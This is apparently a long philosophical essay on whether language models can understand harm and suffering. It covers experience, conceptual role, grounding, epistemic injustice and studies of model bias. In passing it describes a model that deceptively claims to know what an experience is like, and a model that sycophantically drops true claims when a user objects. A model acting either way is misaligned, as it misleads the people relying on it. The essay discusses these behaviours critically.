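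Cath himself supplies much of the case for the second answer. In the 2024 book, he treats the three grades as a useful rule of thumb but prefers to measure how accurately a person can imagine an experience and how well she can recognise it. This measure doesn't depend on how she acquired those abilities. Someone with severe aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, may be worse at imagining looking round a room he has often been in than a good visualiser who has only seen a photograph of it. Cath's account also fits well with the philosopher Andrew Lee's view of phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use to think about how experiences feel. For Lee, a concept is phenomenal because it enables its owner to recognise, imagine and think about an experience, even if she has not had that experience herself.

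A supporter of models can build on this by arguing that the reader's time on the ward helps her now only through the trace it left in her. She uses that trace to work out how light affects sleep, how lack of sleep affects fear, and which change would make the night worse. If training has given a model a state with the same function, it seems arbitrary to refuse the model silver because of how the state came about. A surgeon could in principle have implanted the reader's trace, as in the cases Lewis allows, and she would be no worse at imagining the cell.

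This is a strong argument against requiring past experience, but it doesn't show that feeling is unnecessary. Cath takes imagining an experience to mean simulating it, and he thinks a simulation is more accurate the more of the original's felt qualities it shares. Remembering a miserable night, for example, is itself slightly miserable. If a model's states have no felt qualities, they share none with the prisoner's, however well the model predicts what he will say. The model then remains at bronze on Cath's revised account, as it did on the first.

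To get from there to silver, a supporter must also claim either that a state with all the same functions would be felt, or that the value of silver doesn't depend on felt qualities. Some philosophers of mind believe the first claim, but nobody has shown that it is true of any current model. On the second, the ambulance officer's advantage over the clerk is that she makes better judgments, for instance about what would frighten a new recruit or which sentence in a soldier's letter is meant to hide something. A model that judged such things as well as she does would have the same advantage.

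An advantage of the second claim is that researchers can test part of it by comparing judgments. But it partly addresses a different question, because good judgment about how people feel shows an understanding of harm's causes and effects, which is not the same as knowing what the harm is like.

The defensible grade for current models is bronze, possibly a very full bronze. A case for silver has to rest on one of those two claims.

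### The risk of overrating partial knowledge

People who partly know what an experience is like can easily overestimate how much they know. Cath describes a 2017 charity event in Australia at which chief executives slept outside to raise money for homeless people, and some put on virtual reality headsets that simulated homelessness. Critics called it tone-deaf. The executives knew that the simulation wasn't real, that it would end soon, and that they could take the headset off.

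Partial knowledge can also lead to false beliefs. Cath discusses the philosopher Helen Ngo's point that a white person who tries a simulation of everyday racism may decide that the slights are not so bad, because they feel different to her than to someone who has faced them all his life. Cath (2025) still defends a qualified version of the claim that virtual reality can help, in *Virtual Reality and Knowing What It Is Like*, a talk in Melbourne.

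Other critics think it is arrogant even to try to imagine another person's suffering. Kind quotes Laurence Thomas, who says that few things could be more insensitive than a man telling a woman who has been raped that he can imagine how she feels. Kind points out that this shows at most that people shouldn't try, and leaves open whether they could succeed. Cath adds that people sometimes have a duty to try. For example, someone whose partner lives with a serious disability ought to learn something of what that is like, even though the knowledge will be incomplete.

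Much of the offence comes from the implication that the speaker has had the experience. Cath observes that listeners usually infer this when someone says without qualification that she knows what an experience is like. An assistant that made this claim to the prisoner would mislead him, however many accounts it had learned from. He could not tell from its prose that it lacked the experience, because a model trained on memoirs can imitate writers who lived through what they describe. The assistant could instead tell him that it has only other people's accounts to go on, and ask how his forty days differed from theirs.

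## The view that the structure of language is enough

On both views so far, felt experience is the standard, and the question is how close an account can bring someone to it. A third view starts from how concepts relate to one another. A child can learn what a debt is without ever owing anything, by hearing that people lend money, that borrowers have to pay it back, and that those who don't may lose their house. On this view, having the concept of harm similarly means having a state that stands in the right relations to other concepts, such as injury, fear, blame and repair, and text carries those relations.

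*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a role in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or, for very large parcels, bigger than a house. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so the things the word refers to can't determine the concept. Very roughly, people call something a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced as a new way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with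 them.

Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory, and it suits harm at least as well as it suits stamps. A broken nose and a detention order with the wrong name on it look nothing alike, but in both cases someone ends up worse off or denied what he was due, people ask who was responsible, and somebody may owe treatment, an apology or compensation. Anyone who knows these connections can recognise a kind of harm she has never come across, such as a caller using a copy of a grandson's voice to try to steal an old woman's savings.

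Piantadosi and Hill think text reveals how concepts are connected because people used those concepts to produce it. They compare recovering the connections from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Text records only a small part of how people use their concepts, but mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a one-dimensional record of it. That result suggests that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text, though it doesn't prove that text contains enough information about harm.

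Even words for pain get some of their meaning from related words. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, describes the McGill Pain Questionnaire, in which patients choose words for the quality of their pain. A doctor learns little from "throbbing" alone except that the patient is in distress, but beside "flickering", "quivering", "pulsing" and "beating", the word clearly describes a sensation that comes and goes in a rhythm. Trott still regards the questionnaire as a partial and very lossy map of pain, and quotes the writer Elaine Scarry, who argues that physical pain destroys language.

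The theory therefore works better for the injustice in the prisoner's account than for the suffering. His detention was unjust because of the relations between an order, a name, an authority and what that authority owed him. Someone who grasps those relations seems to have grasped the injustice. But suffering is a felt state that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it, and a concept of suffering has to be about that state. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this. They treat reference, the link between a word and what it stands for, as an aspect of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. They treat valence, or how good or bad something is, the same way, and it obviously matters for suffering.

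### Burge's patient and his community

Faulkner discusses a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, an example from Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979). Burge's argument has three steps.

1. The patient has many true beliefs about arthritis. For example, he has had it for years, and it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, but gives this up when his doctor corrects him.
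2. Now imagine that the patient has lived the same life from birth, with the same body, the same pains and the same words in his ears, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints.
3. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how else the patient could have picked up the notion. So he has no beliefs about arthritis at all.

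The patient's thoughts differ between the two cases only because other people use a word differently. This helps the case for models in two ways. He can have the concept while getting an important fact about it wrong, and his pains don't determine which concept he has, because they are the same in both communities.

However, the relations among his own thoughts are also the same in both cases. If Burge is right, what a person's concepts are about depends partly on the community, not only on the relations among that person's thoughts. This explanation differs from Piantadosi and Hill's, but both imply that a speaker can have a concept without the matching experience.

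Many philosophers say that the patient shares the concept because he defers to people who know better, but it isn't obvious that a model can do this. *Reference without Deference*, by Cappelen and Deutsch, distinguishes epistemic deference, which is believing what experts tell you about arthritis, from semantic deference, which is wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use the word. A model may not want to refer to anything. It may withdraw a claim about the thigh when a doctor corrects it, as the patient does. But if it would withdraw a true claim just as readily when a user contradicted it, it would only be agreeing with whoever spoke last.

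Cappelen and Deutsch think that sharing a meaning requires neither kind of deference, and point out that Burge's 1979 paper never mentions deference. Someone who trusts a religious guru over doctors is still talking about arthritis when he uses the word. Max can use the name "Alfred" to refer to a man he knows little about, except that the man is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. People who share a meaning have a causal or historical connection in common. This fits harm well, since it is hard to say whether the experts on harm are doctors, judges or former prisoners, and people talk about harm without deciding.

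*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model may inherit what a word refers to from the community whose writing it was trained on, in much the same way that people do. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any perceptual contact with it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model doesn't need the patient's respect for doctors, as long as its use of a word descends from the community's use in the right way.

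### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) devised a thought experiment to show that learning from text isn't enough. In the version in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), two English speakers stuck on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

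Suppose one of them reports that he has stepped on a sea urchin and his foot is swelling. The octopus sends back advice about removing the spines and says it is sorry. The advice may help him, but most people feel that the octopus doesn't mean anything by it. It couldn't pick out a sea urchin, or a foot, if someone put one in front of it.

The octopus may have experienced injury, such as losing an arm to an eel, but it still wouldn't know that "hurts" on the cable has anything to do with that injury. It lacks a link between the word and the experience. A language model lacks that link and, as far as anyone knows, the experience too.

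Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so the castaways might never notice the switch. The story's prediction would then be wrong, but the intuition about meaning would remain. Piantadosi and Hill reject that intuition because they think it assumes that reference is the key to meaning. In their view, the octopus can have a concept of a coconut that is missing some parts, including what one looks like, just as people had a concept of water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O.

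Since the octopus story appeared, models have become more multimodal and more often work within systems that use tools, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in looking back at their own paper. A model that processes images might find the sea urchin in a photograph, which the octopus could not do.

### How a model's words could refer to anything

The octopus story is a version of an older puzzle. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word would lead only to other unknown words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this difficulty the vector grounding problem when it arises in language models, because the models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

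They find that researchers use "grounding" for five different things. Take a model's representation of the word "burn":

- **Referential grounding** connects it to actual burns.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to representations of how a burn looks or feels, or of pulling a hand away.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, such as "blister".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
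- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to stored information, such as a first-aid database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. This applies even to sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own solution. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link "burn" to heat on the skin and a jerk of the arm, but have no more direct contact with a stove than a language model.

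On their account, a state refers to something if two conditions hold. It must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, and a history of learning or selection must have given it a function that it can fail to perform. If it could not fail, it could not misrepresent anything, and Harding also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. The causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have passed on the word and the information. A language model's connection to uranium is also indirect, with one more step.

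The second condition is harder for a base model to meet. Its job, predicting the next word, concerns text, and a false sentence can be a good prediction. But when developers train an assistant on human ratings, they reward answers that match the facts, which gives the model the job of getting facts right. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière have since suggested that the first stage of training might be enough in limited domains.

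This is a good case that an assistant's representation of burns can be about burns, but a weaker case that it can represent how a burn feels. Raters can look up the right treatment in a manual, but they can rarely check whether a description of someone's pain is accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière also don't claim that models understand anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

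Floridi and colleagues argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected their words to the world by perceiving it, acting in it and answering to one another for what they claim. A model uses the text they produce. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and Floridi and colleagues distinguish this from learning that Paris is the capital. They accept that the model inherits structure from human grounding, but deny that this gives the model grounding of its own.

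Floridi and colleagues also define when this borrowing succeeds. An answer is sound if a well-informed person could conclude everything it claims from reliable texts on the same question. In symbols, P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), where h is the person's situation, including the question and what she already knows. If someone asks a model what happened to the prisoner, "The authorities held him under another man's name" is sound, but "The guards beat him" isn't, even if beatings are common in prison memoirs. Floridi and colleagues think models will inevitably make such errors because they have no independent way to check a likely sentence against the world.

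They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles themselves rest on bodily experience and social practice. Against Coelho Mollo and Millière, they argue that a model's connection to burns depends entirely on people who have their own connection to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that the connection depends on people, and would say that the same is true of the layman's connection to uranium. But the layman, like the patient with arthritis, understands many other words from experience, and the uranium example doesn't remove that difference between people and the model.

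Floridi and colleagues set a standard for grounding that is very hard to meet. Cameras and robots don't meet it, because they still process representations and lack the experiential access that people have. If only experience counts as grounding, their argument is no longer mainly about text and becomes another form of the view that experience is required.

### Whether good and bad could be swapped

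A further difficulty for the view that relations are enough is that exchanging words with their opposites can leave the relations between them unchanged. "Good" is the opposite of "bad", and "bad" is the opposite of "good", so both statements are still true if we exchange the two words. If we also exchange harm with benefit, fear with hope, and blame with praise, "People fear harm" becomes "People hope for benefit", and "People blame those who harm them" becomes "People praise those who benefit them". The original sentences are true, and so are the new ones.

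If the whole network of concepts worked like this, a model's state for harm would have exactly the same pattern of relations as its state for benefit, and nothing in the pattern would make one of them the concept of something bad. A theory that didn't distinguish harm from benefit would leave out the most important thing about harm, which is that it is bad.

Mathematicians call a rearrangement that preserves every relation a symmetry. The objection fails if the exchange isn't a symmetry, and ordinary writing about suffering is full of relations that the exchange doesn't preserve. For example, exchanging "agony" with "delight" makes "People in agony plead for it to stop" false. Someone defending the swap could also exchange "stop" with "continue", since people do sometimes beg for a pleasure to continue. But they would have to do this everywhere, and "The bus stops to let people on" would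 become "The bus continues to let people on". Words that describe suffering also describe buses and rain, so reversing them disturbs parts of the language that have nothing to do with good or bad.

Injury and benefit are also asymmetrical. A man can lose a leg in a half-second accident, but he can't gain one that way. A cut made in a moment can take weeks to heal, and some damage never heals. People pull away from a hot stove before they have time to think. Prisons need locks and guards to keep people in, whereas people go to a good restaurant willingly. Someone who tried to swap good and bad throughout would need a counterpart for each of these facts, and many of them have none.

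There is some evidence that the relations among words form a pattern distinctive enough to prevent large mistakes of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers aligned the word representations of two languages well enough to translate between them, without knowing in advance which words matched. If the representations had fitted together equally well in several ways, the French word for pain could as easily have been matched with the English word for pleasure. This evidence is indirect, because the work covered vocabulary in general, and opposites such as "pain" and "pleasure" are a hard case because they appear in similar sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical colour codes for a few colour names. It then did well at giving codes for names it had not been shown, so a few known matches were enough to place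 many of the others.

### Newman's objection

The lopsided facts about suffering show that harm and benefit have different places in the network, but not that the network is about harm and benefit at all. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's claim that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that you learn almost nothing from knowing only that some relation with a certain structure exists, because any collection with the right number of members can be given that structure.

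Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman when they argue that a match in structure is too easy to find to establish reference on its own. Suppose the structure is that injury leads to pain and pain leads to pleading. A teaspoon, a chair and a coin have the same structure under a relation defined to hold only from the teaspoon to the chair and from the chair to the coin. The same method works for larger networks, whether or not they are symmetrical, if there are enough objects. So showing that good and bad have different places in the structure doesn't answer Newman's objection.

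The natural reply is that only real relations should count, such as injury causing pain, and not invented ones, such as the relation between the teaspoon and Belgium. But the structure of a model's network can't determine that its links stand for causes. Something outside the network has to do that, and the obvious candidate is the history of the text. People wrote about pain and pleading together because injuries hurt people and the injured pleaded, while the invented relation between Belgium and the teaspoon played no part in what they wrote. This history connects the network to human lives, and the lopsided facts about suffering then help determine which of the model's states corresponds to harm and which to benefit.

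Together, these give a reasonable answer to the swap. They also mean that the structure of language is enough only if it includes how the language came about. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they don't exclude reference, but it contradicts the view that relations among words are enough by themselves.

A narrower swap, which changes only how things feel and leaves every injury, action and sentence as it is, is harder to rule out. Under this swap, a woman who snatches her hand from a stove and begs for help is enjoying herself. She would write exactly what anyone else with a burned hand writes, so no one could detect the difference from text. This case is contradictory if pain is bad because people dislike it and want it to stop, since she does want it to stop. Kahane finds it more plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels. On that view, the case may make sense, and the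 relations among words leave out what makes it different.

Asking a model questions won't reveal whether it has grasped that felt badness. Trott points out that a model could in principle learn from words any task that researchers can express in words, so it could learn how words relate to one another without knowing what they describe. Piantadosi and Hill recommend examining how a model's internal states relate to one another. That wouldn't detect the narrower swap either, but it could show whether the model connects suffering with escape and lasting damage or represents it only as the opposite of pleasure.

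## The view that the record of testimony is the obstacle

A fourth view holds that models are limited less by never having suffered than by whose accounts people wrote down, believed and preserved. A model can learn about harm from the relations among words only if people put the harm into words and others kept them. Suppose the ministry that ran the prisoner's jail published a report every year, while he told his story once, to a clerk who took no notes. A model trained on the surviving records could represent the ministry's version well, but it would have learned nothing of his.

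Few people have defended this view about models in full. Its parts come from work on injustice, pain and trauma, much of it older than language models.

### Harms that had no name

*Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker 2007) describes two injustices that a speaker can suffer. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer believes a speaker less than he should because of a prejudice about who she is, as when a complaints board discounts whatever a prisoner says because he is a convict. Hermeneutical injustice arises at an earlier stage, when a speaker cannot make sense of what happened to her, or cannot get others to, because her society has no concept for it.

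Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in Cornell's nuclear physics department in the 1970s. A professor kept making sexual gestures and remarks to her. The university refused her a transfer, so she quit, and then she could not make an official at the Department of Labor understand why. Women planning a public meeting about such behaviour had no word for it to put on the notices until one of them suggested "sexual harassment".

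Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, explains that such a gap arises because people at the margins of a society have little part in shaping its shared concepts, so what happens to them goes without a name. He is writing about abused children, who are even less likely than Wood to coin a name for what happens to them.

Wood had extensive experience of the harm, but it didn't give her the concept. This is a problem for the view that experience is what a model needs to recognise injustice. A model trained only on text from before 1970 would also have lacked the concept, and giving it feelings would not have helped much.

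Other philosophers have added to Fricker's list, and *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) collects their terms. In testimonial smothering, a speaker cuts her account short because she expects a hostile reception. The prisoner might leave out the drain for fear that the board will think him mad, and a model would then learn from a tidier account with no sign that anything was missing. In willful hermeneutical ignorance, the victims have the concepts, but powerful people choose not to learn them. This is less of a problem for a model if its training data includes the victims' own writing.

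Often there is no record of the victims' testimony, or none in their language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies Fricker's terms for epistemic injustice to languages that many people speak but few write online. A model may mistranslate or overlook what their speakers say, and the training text may lack words for concepts that matter to them.

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, adds that people who undergo an injustice can see features of it that others miss, because they have to deal with it every day. An inspector might read in a prison log that a man "declined exercise" and think no more about it. A former prisoner may know that guards offer exercise at six in the morning through a closed door, and write "declined" if nobody answers. He knows what the entry means, as well as feeling more strongly about it than the inspector does. Standpoint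 theorists commonly hold that people don't gain such knowledge automatically, but reach it by comparing experiences with others in the same position.

Outsiders can still learn what the log means. Once the former prisoner has explained it, the inspector knows too. A model could also learn it, but if he never explains it in writing, the model has only the log.

### Pain and trauma that resist words

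Some harms are hard for anyone to put into words, even to a sympathetic listener. Scarry (1985) argues in *The Body in Pain* that physical pain resists language because it has no object. Fear is of something and love is of someone, so the speaker can point to something in the shared world, but pain isn't of or for anything. She also contrasts the sufferer's certainty with the doubt of anyone who hears about the pain. A doctor may believe in a tumour because it shows on an X-ray, yet disbelieve the patient's pain and prescribe too little for it.

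Since people in great pain can say so little, others often speak for them. Scarry lists doctors, lawyers, artists and Amnesty International. If she is right, much of what a model learns about extreme pain will come from people who were not in pain when they wrote.

The limits of language may not be the only reason people's accounts of pain are incomplete. Scarry quotes Virginia Woolf's complaint that English has no words for the headache. *Muscular Sanity*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, contrasts Woolf's fiction with her writing about her own pain and asks whether shame held her back more than any weakness in the language. If shame is the cause, writers could reveal more under different conditions, such as anonymity.

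In *Bearing Witness*, the psychoanalyst Dori Laub makes a claim about extreme trauma that resembles Scarry's. He argues that massive trauma disables the mind's ability to register it, so a survivor who starts to speak does not yet have an account to pass on. The listener has come for "a record that has yet to be made" and helps to make it by listening. A listener can also prevent the record from being made. *The healing witness* recounts Laub's discussion of a film in which people tell a camp survivor that he must have made up his story.

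Laub's best-known case is a woman who remembered four chimneys blowing up at Auschwitz, though only one did. Historians thought the mistake discredited her. A psychoanalyst replied that she was testifying to something more important, an event that nobody there had thought possible. *Between History and Psychoanalysis* (Trezise, 2008) uses the case to examine how these two ways of receiving testimony conflict. AI developers face a similar conflict when they choose training text. If they select for factual accuracy, they may lose her account, and if they don't, a model may learn that four chimneys blew up.

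Some testimony says only that the experience can't be described. *Testimony 1301* in Narratives of War, an online archive of Ukrainian accounts, is dated 27 October 2022 and reads in full "I can't describe it", in English and Ukrainian. According to *Trauma, memory, testimony*, Holocaust survivors typically say much the same. People also say it about weddings and mountain views, so the sentence is informative mainly to a reader who knows where and when it was written. A model trained on it without the heading would learn nothing from it about the war.

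Not all of the worst harms are beyond words, and many survivors have described at length what happened to them. Belau, in *Trauma and the Material Signifier*, warns against idealizing the incomprehensibility of trauma. A reader who has decided in advance that such things are unsayable has an excuse for not reading survivors' accounts.

### What developers remove

Developers usually filter abuse and pornography out of web text before training a model on it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined whether such filters flag text about some groups more often than others. They ran four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers once an assistant is in use, on sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those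 mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Llama-Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. In 16 cases, they gave first-person testimony as a reason for keeping the sentence. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not describe the web as a whole. Most sentences that mention a transgender woman are also not her own testimony. The audit makes it likely that word lists remove some testimony, but it doesn't measure how much.

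Ordinary quality rules can also filter out testimony. Stranisci and colleagues first used standard rules to drop very short documents, such as those with fewer than five sentences. The Ukrainian testimony is only one sentence long, so such a rule would drop it.

### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Even if developers kept every account, a model might not be able to identify who wrote each one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that web text rarely includes its author's identity. When a text mentions that someone is blind, a sighted person may well have written it. A model asked to speak as a blind person could therefore repeat what sighted people imagine blindness is like.

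To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered questions as members of a group, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Others answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave 100 answers to each question in each persona. The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers on six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity across the four models.

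When asked what life is like, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. But the highest count, 23 of 24, was for White people, and White Americans have not been excluded from the written record. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, while others do mention it. So models can portray a group as outsiders see it even when the web has plenty of the group's own writing.

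When the researchers prompted the models with names such as Darnell Pierre instead of asking for a Black man's perspective, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black respondents, though not all the way. This suggests that the models had learned something from Black writers that the label "Black man" did not bring out.

The models also gave less varied answers than people did. When answering as non-binary people, they often talked about having their pronouns ignored. Real respondents raised complications that the models left out. One used both "he" and "they", and another mentioned misconceptions about who counts as non-binary. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards likely answers, and they expect newer models to have the same problem.

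*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a follow-up with later models, compared simulated answers with real ones from large surveys. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models' answers. The paper calls this the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerate the differences between groups. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if every simulated conservative gives nearly the same answer and every simulated liberal gives another, there is little variety within either group and politics explains almost all the variation.

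People stereotype in a similar way. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that stereotypes about how other groups see things come from the simplified stories people tell about those groups rather than from real differences in perception. A model trained on the web learns from those stories as well as from the groups themselves.

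### Whose feelings a model rates as stronger

Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise less with members of other groups. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested whether models reproduce this. They used 6,050 events that people had described from their own lives, such as feeling sad after dozens of job rejections. They told a model that it was, say, a white person and that the event had happened to a Black person, then asked it to rate the emotion's intensity from 0 to 100. They tried every pairing within a set of 18 racial and ethnic labels, 21 nationalities and five religions, on four openly available models.

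For each pairing they averaged the ratings over all events. They then converted the averages to z-scores, which count how many standard deviations each one lies above or below the mean for all pairings. The empathy gap, δ, is a subtraction:

δ = (mean z-score for pairs in the same group) − (mean z-score for pairs in different groups)

A positive δ means the model rates the same event as more intense when both people belong to the same group. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average gap, 2.11. Its gap on the basic race test was 1.73, or about 27 points on the 100-point scale. Qwen-2-7B and Mistral-7B averaged 1.20 and 0.77. The larger Llama-3.1-70B averaged only 0.13, and its gap was negative in five of its seven tests on religion.

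Hou and colleagues asked the model to play someone with a particular identity, and an accurate imitation of a biased reader would be biased, so the ratings don't show that a model can't tell how sad a rejected applicant feels. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to keep strictly to its role, the gaps mostly grew. Among the nationalities, its lowest rating came when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's feelings, which looks more like a guess about that conflict than a failure to understand the event. The evidence about people comes from other studies that used different tasks, so it is unclear whether any of these models exaggerates human bias.

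The contrast between the two Llama models matters most for the view that the record is the obstacle. They probably learned from much the same text, yet one had a large gap and the other almost none. A lopsided record may therefore affect some models much more than others.

### Who labels the harm

Developers also depend on people to label which texts are harmful, and those people disagree partly because of who they are. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a post was about (insiders) with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave clearly lower ratings than insiders only for posts about Asian people, a pattern the paper calls missed harm. They gave higher ratings for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, which it calls amplified harm. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced. Labels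 that overstate harm can also do damage if a filter trained on them removes what insiders write about themselves.

Both terms assume that the insiders are right, but insiders also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that sorting raters into insiders and outsiders hides the differences among insiders. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, both to themselves and to others, and this was not because the images depicted women. Women may have seen something in the images that men missed, or they may have seen the same thing and minded it more.

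Standpoint theory predicts the first. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a design that could help distinguish the two. The researchers chose posts that contain no slurs and look like policy concerns or factual claims, but that a person with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently. Raters must explain each label in at least 50 words. If raters with that experience keep pointing to an implication that the others never mention, that would support the standpoint claim better than a difference in scores would.

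### What many accounts show together

A defender of models can also use the history of sexual harassment. In 1974 Lin Farley was teaching a course at Cornell about women and work. As the women in her class described their jobs, she noticed that every one of them had quit or been fired because of how men behaved. Each could have taken her own case for bad luck, but they saw the pattern when they compared cases. A model has read more accounts than any class could hear, from more groups and countries, so it might connect a maid's reason for leaving with a typist's even if they describe it in different words.

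Ronald Melzack, who helped create the McGill Pain Questionnaire, worked from words patients already used, but he found an order among them that no patient had pointed out. Scarry reports that a patient who chooses "searing", "pulsing" and "shooting" gives the doctor a clue about whether to suspect arthritis, cancer or nerve damage. She takes this as evidence that patients' voices are reliable, which limits her own claim that pain resists language.

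Farley and Melzack were looking for a pattern, however, while models are trained to predict text. In 1970 many people would have called the professor's behaviour flirting, and a model trained on text from that time would have learned to call it that too. It might still have grouped the women's accounts together internally, because their shared elements (a superior, a refusal, a resignation) help to predict how each account continues. Researchers could check this by training a model only on text from before 1970 and testing whether its activations separate these accounts from other complaints about work. If so, the model would have had part of the concept before anyone had named it. Without such a test, the reply is plausible but unproven for harms that still have no name. It is much stronger for harms that victims have already named in writing that most people never read.

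### Which gaps better data could fill

Some accounts exist but never reach a model. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's people have never used the internet, and note that some cultures prefer speech to writing. Developers could loosen crude filters, and archives could digitise, translate and record more testimony, with the speakers' consent. Developers could also link texts to what their authors say about themselves, and Wang and colleagues exempt models trained on such data from their conclusions.

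More data would not settle whom to believe. If developers add the prisoner's account to a corpus that also contains the ministry's denial, somebody still has to decide how the model should treat the conflict when a user asks what happened. Counting texts would favour the ministry, because its version appears in more of them.

More data would not supply the felt part of suffering either. A complete archive would still consist of descriptions, and a reader with no feelings to draw on would remain at Cath's bronze grade. So the record is a better explanation than inexperience for a model's failure to recognise an injustice or trace its causes, but not for its ignorance of what forty days alone are like.

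The hardest gaps to fill are accounts that nobody has given. The dead can't give theirs. Some survivors may yet find the words to add theirs if someone listens well, as Laub describes, but others don't want to speak. Student comments on a university blog, *Trauma, Testimony and Silence*, discuss Lia Kent's work on Timor-Leste, where people kept silent about past violence to protect themselves and their families. A developer who filled in their accounts would be overriding their decision to stay silent.

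## What people know of harms and sensations they have never had

Even a complete archive of testimony wouldn't teach a reader without feelings what suffering is like. How much else that reader would miss is partly an empirical question, since some people have to learn about a common sensation entirely from others. People blind from birth learn about colour this way, and the very few people born unable to feel pain learn about pain this way. If they understand colour or pain well, at least part of that understanding doesn't require experience.

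Most of the studies measure what people can judge, predict or explain. They therefore provide evidence about whether people can recognise harm and follow its causes and effects, but much weaker evidence about whether people know what it is like to experience it.

### Colour and appearance without sight

John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. He thought a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the word but might take it to describe how the flower feels.

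*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compares two explanations of how blind people learn what things look like. They might remember what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. Or they might infer a thing's appearance from the kind of thing it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, even if nobody has described one to her.

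The two explanations predict different mistakes. If blind people rely on descriptions, they should do worst on features that are hard to put into words, but if they rely on inference, they should do worst on features that don't follow from what kind of animal it is.

Twenty adults blind from birth and twenty sighted adults of similar age and education sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. They made piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The sighted participants also described their piles, which gave the researchers a measure of how easy each feature is to put into words. For each animal, the measure is the chance that two of the words people used, picked at random, are the same:

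D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of times people used a particular word, N is the total number of words used, and the sum runs over all the different words. A score of 1 means everyone used the same word.

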